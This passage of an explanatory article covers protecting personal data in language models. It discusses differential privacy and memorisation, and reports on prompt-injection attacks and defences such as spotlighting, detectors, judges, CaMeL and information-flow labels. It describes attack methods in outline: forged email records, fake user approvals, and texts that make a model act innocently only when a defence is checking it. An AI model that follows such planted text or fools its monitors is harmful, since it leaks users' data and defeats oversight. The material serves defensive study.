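4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
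5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the weights.

Suppose the limit on each email's push is 1, the noise in any one direction is typically about 1, and a batch contains 1,000 emails. If all of them push the weights towards following "kind" with "regards", the total can reach 1,000 and the noise hardly matters. Only Alice's email pushes towards her card number, and its push of at most 1 is no larger than the typical noise. Choosing batches at random adds protection because an attacker can't tell which steps used her email. The software also tracks the total privacy loss, so ε already accounts for repeated passes over the same email.

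### Why very weak noise removed the leak

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on the financial news after planting one nine-digit number in the text. An exposure of 1 means the model gives that number no higher probability than a typical alternative. Test loss measures errors on unseen text, so lower is better.

| Training | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.17 | 31.0 |
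| Private, ε = 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, ε = 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private, ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, ε = 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| Private, ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The number could be extracted only from the model with ordinary training. At ε = 1,000,000,000, the differential privacy formula gives no useful protection, because it would allow almost any increase in probability. Yet exposure fell almost as far as it did under much stricter settings. The formula limits the worst case, and a real leak can be far smaller. Clipping also weakens the influence of an unusual record, even with little noise.

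The same study offers evidence that private models don't memorise less only because they learn less overall. A model trained without privacy, using a simpler optimisation method, had a much worse test loss of 1.86 but an exposure of 9.5. The private models predicted ordinary text better and memorised the number less.

Kapelinski and Kreutz nevertheless found that slower learning can explain most of the apparent benefit of private training, which usually uses large batches and so adjusts the weights fewer times. In their tests on four models, cutting ordinary training from about 2,400 adjustments to 300 reduced memorisation, on average, by as much as the large-batch setup typically used for private training. Adding clipping and noise to that setup, at ε = 8 or ε = 2, did not reduce memorisation further by a statistically significant amount. A fair test of private training therefore needs a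 comparison model trained with the same number of adjustments.

Noor and colleagues matched these conditions and found that noise did matter when secrets appeared many times. Clipping alone raised the number of copies at which a model revealed at least half of the secrets from ten to 50 for Llama-3.2-1B and from ten to 20 for Gemma-2-2B, but did not change it for Gemma-3-1B. With noise added to reach ε = 5, the attacks recovered no secrets from any of the four models tested, even at 50 copies.

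### When a secret appears more than once

The formula limits the effect of one record. If a secret appears in k records, they can together increase the probability by a factor of up to e^(kε), ignoring δ. At ε = 1, ten records allow a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

Whether this still offers protection depends on how hard the secret is to guess. If a card number has a billion possible values, a 22,000-fold increase brings the chance of a correct guess to about one in 45,000. For a password that already had a one in 10,000 chance of being guessed, the formula no longer guarantees any protection.

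The suggested-reply study tested passwords of this kind, with ten copies of each. At ε = 1, Jayaraman and colleagues recovered no secrets apart from two cases of a single password, which they think may have been due to chance. The guarantee set only an upper limit on the leak, and that limit allowed a worse result. The model's perplexity on unseen text, which is roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 48.3 to 59.1.

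Downey and colleagues also found that private training protected data better than its guarantee requires. When each of 50 planted sentences appeared in 256 training examples, their pretrained model completed all 50 after ordinary training and none after private training at ε = 8.

Differential privacy with a weak setting can fail when a secret appears many times in the training data. Jayaraman and colleagues trained another model at ε = 100 and planted each secret between 100 and 1,000 times. Their attack recovered up to 27 passwords and about four email addresses, but no matching email-password pairs.

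Lukas and colleagues found a leak even at ε = 8, a level similar to those Apple and Google had used in products. Their privacy guarantee applied to individual sentences. The table shows the results for a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, fine-tuned on European court cases.

| Defence | Personal data extracted | Right name chosen from 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 70% | 9 |
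| Private training | 3% | 8% | 14 |
| Scrubbing | 0% | 1% | 16 |
| Both | 0% | 1% | 16 |

The zeros for scrubbing may understate leaks, because the researchers used automatic tagging software both to remove personal data and to identify it when measuring leaks. Names that the software missed might not have been counted as leaks. The 3% is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because only about 3% of the items that the private model produced were real.

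The private models still leaked repeated information, but they never revealed an item that occurred only once. The one trained on Enron mail revealed email addresses, which are often based on a person's name, but no real phone numbers. Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record, whereas a leak can harm the person the record is about. If several of Alice's coworkers mention her illness, the model can learn about it without depending on any one message.

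### What counts as one record?

The developer decides what the guarantee treats as one record, and this can matter as much as the value of ε.

| Protected unit | What the guarantee covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence or short passage | One passage containing Alice's number | Other passages with the number, even in the same email |
| Email | Her whole message | Bob's reply quoting it, and forwarded copies |
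| User | All the mail in her account | Copies in other people's accounts |

Suppose ten emails contain Alice's number, spread across the accounts of Alice, Bob and a hotel clerk. If differential privacy protects each email at ε = 1, the ten emails together can make a given output up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Protecting each user at the same ε lowers that limit to e³, or about 20, however many copies each account holds. But this usually takes more noise or more users, because it has to hide the influence of a whole mailbox. Protecting everyone who shares a secret would be even harder, because the developer rarely knows in advance who they are.

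### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. At the time, it was the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee covers all of its original training data, whereas private fine-tuning covers only the data added at that stage.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it wrote the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some text.

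In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model learns essentially nothing about a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally learn one that appears in many. When data clearly belongs to particular users, as email does, they recommend protecting each user instead of each sequence. The guarantee also treats repeated sequences as separate records. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence at ε = 2 would allow an output's probability to change by a factor of about 1.2 million.

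Private training lowered the model's quality considerably. VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Sinha and McKenna judged it about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier. According to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*, Google has released the tools it used so that other developers can train models privately.

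Private models also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. On scientific topics, the original articles supported 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, the private model, and 50.4% of those made by Gemma 3. When VaultGemma hadn't learned a fact, it often wrote something false instead of leaving the fact out.

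A training procedure that protects Alice's card number by suppressing rare information also suppresses useful facts that appear only once. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, it learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the training data.

VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't extend to later training. Kapelinski and Kreutz fine-tuned it without privacy protection, and the planted identifiers reached an average exposure of 3.6, about the same as in Gemma 3. In tests by Noor and colleagues, VaultGemma resisted extraction better than the other models after ordinary fine-tuning, revealing fewer than half of the secrets when the training data held 50 copies of each. The two results are compatible because a model can give a secret an unusually high probability without writing it out.

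### Deleting a secret after training

If Alice discovers that a model has learned her card number, the surest fix is to remove every copy from the training data and retrain the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable.

Further training doesn't reliably erase memorised data as a side effect. In the *Hubble* experiments, models forgot passages they had seen only early in training. But when Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model privately on new articles, they found no significant loss of what it had learned in its original training. The VaultGemma technical report likewise warns that private fine-tuning does not erase personal data the model has already memorised.

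It is also hard to confirm that unlearning has worked. A model may stop revealing a secret when given ordinary prompts but still reveal it when given others, as ChatGPT did with memorised passages. A stricter test would check whether the exposure of Alice's number has fallen to the level expected by chance. Even successful unlearning can't change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. An attacker with both versions could compare them to look for what the developer removed.

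### Blocking copied output

A developer can leave the model unchanged and add a filter that stops it from displaying text copied from the training data. Such a filter works best on long passages. It would probably miss a card number, because it can't block every short match without also blocking ordinary phrases.

A filter could instead look for anything that resembles a card number. An attacker might get around it by asking for the digits as words or with other characters between them. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite earlier work in which changes to the prompt or the style of the output defeated such filters. The filter could also block legitimate replies, such as Bob's reply giving the hotel the number it needs.

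Jayaraman and colleagues point out that filtering out questions with words such as "password" would also make suggested replies less useful, because people often use those words in ordinary messages.

### Why these defences don't protect the mailbox

Even with strict private training, Bob's assistant can copy Alice's number from her email when he asks it to finish the hotel booking. This doesn't break the privacy guarantee, which only limits how much a record can affect the model through training, because the assistant is reading the email to answer a request. Deduplicating the training data doesn't prevent the copying either, since the assistant needs only one copy of the email. Nor does unlearning, because it changes the model's weights without removing the email from the mailbox.

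Researchers have also applied differential privacy to systems that retrieve documents while answering, but Ramesh and colleagues note that the guarantee is still hard to maintain over many queries. Differential privacy also has a more basic conflict with Bob's request for Alice's card, because it would limit how much the answer could depend on any one email, and the answer he needs depends entirely on hers.

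## Can a model be trained, or a filter built, to resist hostile text?

Training and filters both help, but neither makes an assistant safe. They stop most known attacks, and in Anthropic's 2026 tests its best-protected assistant resisted every attempt. But when researchers let attackers study a defence and keep trying, the attackers beat nearly every defence tested. Filters also raise false alarms, and some newer attacks contain no instruction for a filter or model to recognise.

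### Marking text that comes from outside

Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. In one version, the software puts random markers around each email, replaces the spaces between words with a short random string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. Because the markers are random, an attacker can't predict and imitate them. But spotlighting works only if the model obeys the developer's instruction about the marked text.

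Developers can also add a reminder after the outside text, as in prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request there. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a reminder's position matters a great deal. Explaining prompt injection to Google's Gemini before it read the hostile text barely helped, but a warning after the text not to reveal private information worked much better. The same warning could also stop Bob's assistant from giving the hotel Alice's card number when Bob wants it to.

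### Detecting hostile text

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of ordinary and hostile text. It gives each email a score, and the software blocks any that score above a threshold. The main difficulty is that ordinary emails are full of instructions too, such as "please send the report".

TaskTracker examines the assistant's model instead of the email. As a model reads, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. TaskTracker records them before and after the model reads the outside text, then calculates:

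score = w · (activations after − activations before)

Here w is a list of weights learned from examples. An email that gives the model a new task should change the activations differently from an ordinary email. The method requires access to the model's internals, so mainly whoever runs the model can use it.

A second language model can also act as a judge. It can take more into account than a classifier can, such as whether an action fits the user's request. Shi and colleagues tested a judge that was given the user's request and the assistant's response but not the outside text. If Bob asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send a card number to a stranger, the judge can detect the mismatch without reading the email that caused it.

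### Training the model itself

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to rank instructions by their source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from emails or web pages last. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, learned from pairs of answers in which one answered the user's request and the other obeyed a hostile instruction in the data. Training made the first kind of answer more probable and the second less probable.

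Google used adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues generated varied conversations containing invented private data, then ran automated attacks to find hostile texts that worked. They paired these texts with safe responses, in which the model carried on with the user's task, and trained Gemini on the pairs. They report no noticeable loss of general ability.

Developers use related methods to stop a model from producing harmful output, such as a fake bank notice:

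- A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds very improbable. It can catch the nonsense suffixes that gradient searches produce, but not a persuasive message in plain English.
- Adversarial training teaches the model to refuse requests that contain known jailbreaks.
- Circuit breakers change the model's activations. Training pushes the activations that normally precede a harmful answer towards a state from which the model can't continue the answer coherently.
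- Input and output classifiers check the request before the model reads it and the answer before the user sees it. An output classifier can catch a fake bank notice however the user disguised the request.

### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of these defences on email, a contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant, written to make it send an email that the user hadn't asked for.

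The contest tested most of the five steps of a real attack. At the easier levels, the user asked for a summary of recent messages, and the hostile email was always among them. At the harder levels, the user asked about a topic, and the attack could work only if the assistant retrieved the hostile email from a database. The email then had to get past the defence and make the model call the email tool with the right recipient and text. At the hardest level, the text had to include a profit forecast from another message in the mailbox, so this level is the closest to stealing Alice's card number.

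Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They couldn't see the assistant's output, but the website showed which steps each submission had passed, and failed attempts carried no penalty.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (0.8%) completed every step. One reason was that wording strong enough to control the model often triggered the detector. The model called the email tool in about 19% of the submissions that a detector caught, but in only 4% of those that got through. However, some of those that got through were harmless emails that participants sent to test the detectors.

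Because attackers can keep trying, Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The second column below covers the data-theft level with the assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. The third column covers only the teams that succeeded, across all levels. The last column shows how often each defence flagged ordinary messages among 1,000 Enron emails.

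| Defence | Teams that stole the figure | Average failed attempts before first success | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported | Does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4.0% or 5.7%, depending on the version |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All together | 17% | Not reported | 10.0% |

The judge was the strongest single defence. In a later test, it caught 99.4% of first-phase emails that had made the model call the tool, while two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%. Many of the attacks read like ordinary work email. In one, a colleague asked for help with a confirmation that the boss was supposedly angry about, and offered pizza and beer in return.

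For the second phase, the organisers improved the detectors, rewrote the judge's instructions and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. But this phase used only the two easier levels, so it didn't test data theft. The organisers also made these changes together, so the results don't show which one helped most.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on models that hadn't taken part. They used no detector and counted how often each model called the email tool without permission.

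| Model | Unauthorised tool calls |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| SecAlign, 70 billion weights | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 22.8% |

GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on earlier tests for agents, which mostly used a few fixed templates. The models in the table are now old, but the attack patterns still have some effect on newer ones. The researchers had a language model write 500 new emails based on techniques from the contest, and did not revise any that failed. Of the 500, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2.

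### Twelve defences broken

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with the search methods described earlier, adapted to each defence. Most of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, whereas the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, succeeded against spotlighting about 1% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search against a model using spotlighting, the success rate rose above 95%, because the search kept whatever wording worked despite the markers. Prompt sandwiching failed in the same way. The false access check described earlier got past it, because repeating the user's request doesn't help if the model treats the harmful action as part of that request.

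| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model against harmful output | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Text classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Text classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the assistant | 95% |

These rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Attacks on MELON show what an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the assistant normally, then again with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the assistant tries the same action both times, the outside text probably caused it. A search for attack texts succeeded 76% of the time when it used no information about MELON. When it used full details of the defence, it found texts that told the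 model to behave innocently whenever its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

Google had already seen the same problem in its own model. Shi and colleagues collected hostile texts that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which had undergone adversarial training. They then adapted the attacks to the new model. In one test, the attacker shared a calendar event containing hidden instructions, and the attack succeeded if the model copied the user's passport number into the event's description. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 94.6% of conversations with Gemini 2.5, compared with 100% with Gemini 2.0.

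Combining defences worked much better. When the researchers added the warning about private information to Gemini 2.5, the same kind of attack succeeded 6.2% of the time, compared with 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 with the warning alone. They caution that the warning may suit this simple test too well and work less well against an attack that takes several steps.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Most of the difference between the results of *LLMail-Inject* and *The Attacker Moves Second* comes from what the researchers counted. The 0.8% in *LLMail-Inject* is a share of all submissions, including first tries and experiments. The rates above 90% in *The Attacker Moves Second* measure how often an attack worked after a search had refined it. When Abdelnabi and colleagues counted teams instead of submissions, more than half of the teams beat spotlighting and the text classifier, even at the data-theft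 level.

The attackers also had different advantages. Nasr and colleagues used a great deal of computing power, and when they attacked a text classifier, their search could use its confidence score. Contest participants learned only whether they had passed each step, and their emails also had to produce the exact recipient and content.

SecAlign appears in both studies, so its results show how one defence holds up against stronger attackers. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it 2% of the time, emails people had written to beat other models 32%, and a search aimed at SecAlign itself 96%. The tasks differed, so the attacker's effort may not explain the whole increase.

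Studies of combined defences have reached different results. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks kept working even against several detectors combined. In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. That set was more varied, as it included a text classifier, a judge and a check on the model's activations. But the phase lasted only five weeks, and nobody used the defences' scores to search for attacks that would get past them. The result is good evidence that varied defences make attacks harder, but weaker evidence that they would stop a well-equipped attacker.

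### Why most alarms would be false

Hostile emails are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Bob's company receives 100,000 emails, one of which is hostile. A detector catches every hostile email but also flags 1% of ordinary ones:

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

If Bob received 100 emails a day at these rates, he would see about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every two or three years. By the time a real one came, he would probably have stopped reading the alarms. If the software deleted flagged emails without asking him, he would lose one genuine message a day.

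Real detectors can do worse. At the false-alarm rates measured on the Enron emails, the judge would raise 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 emails, and all the LLMail-Inject defences together would raise 10,000. The text classifier raised none in 1,000 emails, but that sample is too small to rule out a few hundred in 100,000.

Published accuracy figures can hide how many false alarms a filter would raise in a real mailbox, because attacks usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of ordinary email. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that measures how far an email's meaning has shifted from a clean version of the same text. On data from LLMail-Inject, it was over 90% accurate with every model tested and flagged about 2.9% of clean texts on average. Over 95% of its alarms were correct, but half the test cases were attacks.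 If only one email in 100,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 3,000 would be correct. An assistant reading a stranger's email also wouldn't have a clean version to compare it with.

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Checking only before the assistant does something risky, such as sending a card number to a new address, also reduces false alarms, because the detector makes far fewer checks.

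### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In a December statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also advised users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad ones, such as to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people. Filters that classify incoming text usually miss them, because spotting such an attack is like spotting a lie without knowing the facts. The paper's example is a 2025 email, apparently the one from ShadowLeak. OpenAI reports that it worked 50% of the time in testing, whereas Radware had reported success in every test. ChatGPT's training makes it refuse in most attacks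 that OpenAI knows of. For the rest, the company relies on limiting what a deceived agent can do.

VentureBeat reports more detailed figures from Anthropic, dated February 2026, for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% after 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%, so some cases must have been much harder than others, as in the Gray Swan contest.

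Results for agents that use a web browser improved quickly. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 was 3.7% without added protection and zero across 129 test scenarios with it. One layer of this protection scans incoming text before the model reads it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

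How much these figures mean depends on the attacker. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work. This is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but it may not find a new kind of attack. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connected apps. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempted attacks in June, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that training now seems to make attacks much harder. Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

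### Attacks that contain no instruction

Training a model to ignore instructions in emails doesn't help against attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such attacks in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

Email software gives the assistant's model a structured record of each message, with labelled fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender field, so the assistant can normally rely on it, but the body of an attacker's email is written by the attacker. An attacker can include text in the body that imitates the end of one record and the start of another. Ordinary software would treat all of this text as part of the body, but the model may read it as a second email from whatever sender the attacker has chosen.

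Suppose the forged record is an email that contains no instructions for the assistant and looks like a message from the hotel giving a new address for payment details. Bob then asks his assistant to send Alice's card number to the hotel. The assistant does what Bob asked, but uses the stranger's address.

Ordinary programs prevent this kind of forgery by altering any punctuation in the body that could be mistaken for the record's own. That isn't enough for a language model, which can mistake even a rough imitation for the real thing. On structured records such as emails and calendar entries, the attack worked 31% to 43% of the time across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It still worked about 39% of the time on GPT-5.2 when the researchers replaced quotation marks with dollar signs. The researchers also made ChatGPT and Claude name the wrong sender when a user asked who had written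 an email.

In tests of an agent running on GPT-5.2, attacks using false data succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the hostile instructions used in ordinary prompt injection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier, caught about a third of the hostile instructions but none of the 108 data attacks. A judge that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request only reduced the data attacks' success rate to 45.4%, because those actions did match the request.

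Choi and colleagues had more success attaching a random code, which a stranger can't guess, to the name of each field. In tests of the models alone, this cut the attack success rate on structured records to 3% or less. In the full agent tests, the rate was still 28.7%, mostly because the agent counted forged entries when it processed a whole list, such as a set of bank payments. Removing all suspicious punctuation from emails also worked, but it damaged web addresses and file names, and the models answered far fewer ordinary questions correctly.

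The attacker has to know the format of the records. For assistants that run on a company's servers, the researchers used jailbreaks to make the model reveal the format, but this may not always work.

### The argument that prompt injection can't be fully prevented

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data is not enough to solve the problem. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether it is right to share information depends on the setting. For example, an assistant may send Alice's card number to a hotel for a booking that Bob wants, but it shouldn't send the number to that hotel if nobody has asked for a room.

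Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the world, such as whether Bob really approved it.
2. The assistant doesn't see these facts directly. It sees some information that it can verify and some that it can't.
3. For some actions, an honest situation and an attack look exactly the same to the assistant. An email says that Bob has approved sending the card number, and in one case this is true and in the other a stranger made it up.
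4. The assistant must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both cases.
5. It acts wrongly in the attack with probability p and refuses wrongly in the honest case with probability 1 − p. The two always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

An assistant that sends the number 10% of the time would fall for one such attack in ten and refuse nine honest requests in ten. Better training can't improve both figures, because nothing the assistant sees distinguishes the attacks from the honest requests.

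To show that such attacks work, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write emails meant to make an assistant send a reply when its user had asked only for information, such as a summary. The model could revise each email up to 14 times in each of three runs, and it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6. It usually forged an earlier message from the user in the quoted part of the email. The best of these emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 without changes. Two text classifiers could barely tell emails with false claims of approval from nearly identical ones without them.

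However, the 96.7% figure overstates the danger to Alice's card. The researchers had instructed the assistant to take any action it judged appropriate without asking the user first. They also counted any email it sent as a success, even a harmless confirmation.

One reply to the argument is that the assistant can check the claim, so the two situations in the third step no longer look the same. It could search Bob's sent mail for the message he supposedly wrote, or ask him. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and say their proof doesn't show that every system has indistinguishable cases. They respond that attackers can invent endless situations and each kind of check covers only some of them. But a developer only has to check claims that would justify a dangerous action. Requiring Bob's approval before a card number leaves his mailbox covers every story a stranger might invent, as long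 as Bob can see where the number is going. The assistant is then no longer fully autonomous, though, and full autonomy is the case that worries the researchers most.

Another reply is that wrongly sending the number is worse than wrongly refusing to send it. After a wrong refusal, Bob can send the number himself in a minute, whereas a wrong disclosure gives a thief Alice's card number. A developer can therefore set p to zero for card numbers and accept the refusals, while letting the assistant confirm meetings freely. The proof rules out an assistant that is both perfectly safe and perfectly helpful in these cases, but it allows a safe one that sometimes refuses legitimate requests.

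The proof also doesn't show how often such cases arise. Users can make them rarer by stating limits. In another of the paper's tests, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a request to write to someone outside the company. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside emails needed their approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%. Nobody was trying to deceive the assistant in this test, so it doesn't show how well a stated limit would work against an attacker.

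## Can the surrounding software protect data when the model is fooled?

Ordinary software can usually protect the data if it decides what the assistant may do and the model can't override it. In tests, such designs have cut successful attacks to zero or nearly zero, even when the hostile text fooled the model. But the strictest ones complete far fewer ordinary tasks. They also depend on somebody writing the right rules, and they offer little protection when a user tells the assistant to do whatever an email says.

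Developers who take this approach assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker. They then limit the damage it could do.

### The three things a thief needs

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that data theft requires an assistant with access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. In Alice's case, the private data is her message in Bob's mailbox, the attacker's text is the stranger's email, and the way out could be a tool that sends email. Removing any one of the three stops the theft but also makes the assistant less useful to Bob.

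| What the software removes | Why the theft fails | What Bob loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Alice's message | The assistant has no card number to steal | It can't find the number for the hotel booking |
| Emails from outsiders | The hostile text never reaches the model | It can't summarise or answer messages from new contacts |
| Every way to send data out | The number stays in the mailbox | He has to send each email himself |

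Willison considers the route for sending data out the easiest to remove, and companies usually fix reported flaws by closing it. But they can easily miss another route. ZombieAgent, for example, got around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak. Willison describes two more cases from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved sites, but the list included Anthropic's own file service, so an attacker could make it upload a user's files to the attacker's account there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in those emails could carry data to an outside server when the user opened the messages.

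Other designs let the assistant keep all three capabilities but control how it combines them.

### Separating the reader from the sender

Suppose Bob asks his assistant to find Alice's card number and send it to the hotel. A stranger's hostile email is among the messages the assistant reads. A simple protection divides the work between two models:

1. The reader reads the emails but has no tool for sending anything.
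2. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the sender, the subject and a summary.
3. The sender receives the form, never the emails themselves, and can send a message.

The hostile email may fool the model that reads it, but that model can't send the number. The attack can succeed only if the instruction is still there in the form and then fools the model that sends email too.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested software protections on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents. They first took 22,899 different attack emails that had succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest and tried them on a single-model assistant running GPT-5 mini. Only 649 still worked, and the researchers tested their protections against those.

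| Protection | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| One model, which fills in the form | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate reader and sender, without the form | 2 (0.3%) |
| Separate reader and sender, with the form | 0 |

The separation clearly accounted for most of the protection. However, contestants had written these emails to fool a single model, so none was designed to get through the form. Hostile content still reached the form in 63.7% of cases, and an attacker who knew about the sender might make better use of it. Cheng and Tsao didn't test such attacks or report how many ordinary tasks the divided assistant could complete.

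### Fixing the plan before reading any email

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, decides what to do before any model reads an email. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it would handle Bob's request like this:

1. A planning model receives only Bob's request. It writes a short program that finds Alice's latest email, extracts the card number and sends it to the address Bob gave.
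2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs to extract the number, it calls a second model, which has no tools.
3. The software stores the number without showing it to the planning model, and records where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks these records against the developer's rules and allows or blocks the action.

A hostile email can't add a step, because the program is already written when the second model reads the email. It can still make that model return a false value. This is dangerous if Bob asked the assistant to take the hotel's address from an email, because a stranger could supply a different address. The records would show that the address came from an outside message, and a rule could block its use.

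CaMeL's protection depends on its rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports new tests of CaMeL in which 138 of 141 attacks in one group succeeded with the rules switched off, while every attack failed with them on.

CaMeL's main weakness is that its planning model must write a program to process tool outputs it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that the model therefore has to know the format of every tool's output in advance. Developers can document the formats, but no fixed plan can cover a request such as "do what Alice asks in her email".

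Estimates of how many tasks an assistant can still complete with this protection vary widely. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the standard test mentioned earlier. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own design completed 59 and let through a small share of attacks. These tests used different set-ups, so the differences don't come from CaMeL's design alone.

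### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, in which software attaches labels to data and updates them as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible version from Microsoft. One label shows whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

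For example, Alice and Bob may read Alice's email, while the stranger and Bob may read the stranger's. Only Bob may read both emails, so the assistant may show him a summary of them but may not send it to the stranger.

The developer can let the assistant send data if the decision to send it came from trusted material or if every recipient is already allowed to read it. Bob's request to send the number to the hotel meets the first condition, but a decision prompted by the stranger's email meets neither.

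Applying these rules simply would make an assistant almost useless, because it could no longer take any risky action after reading one outside email. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model, which can still pass the text to a tool without reading it. The planning model can also have an isolated model answer a limited question about the text, such as whether any email asks for a meeting, because a yes or no is too short to contain a hostile instruction. If the task requires the full text, the planning model can open it, but then loses permission for risky actions.

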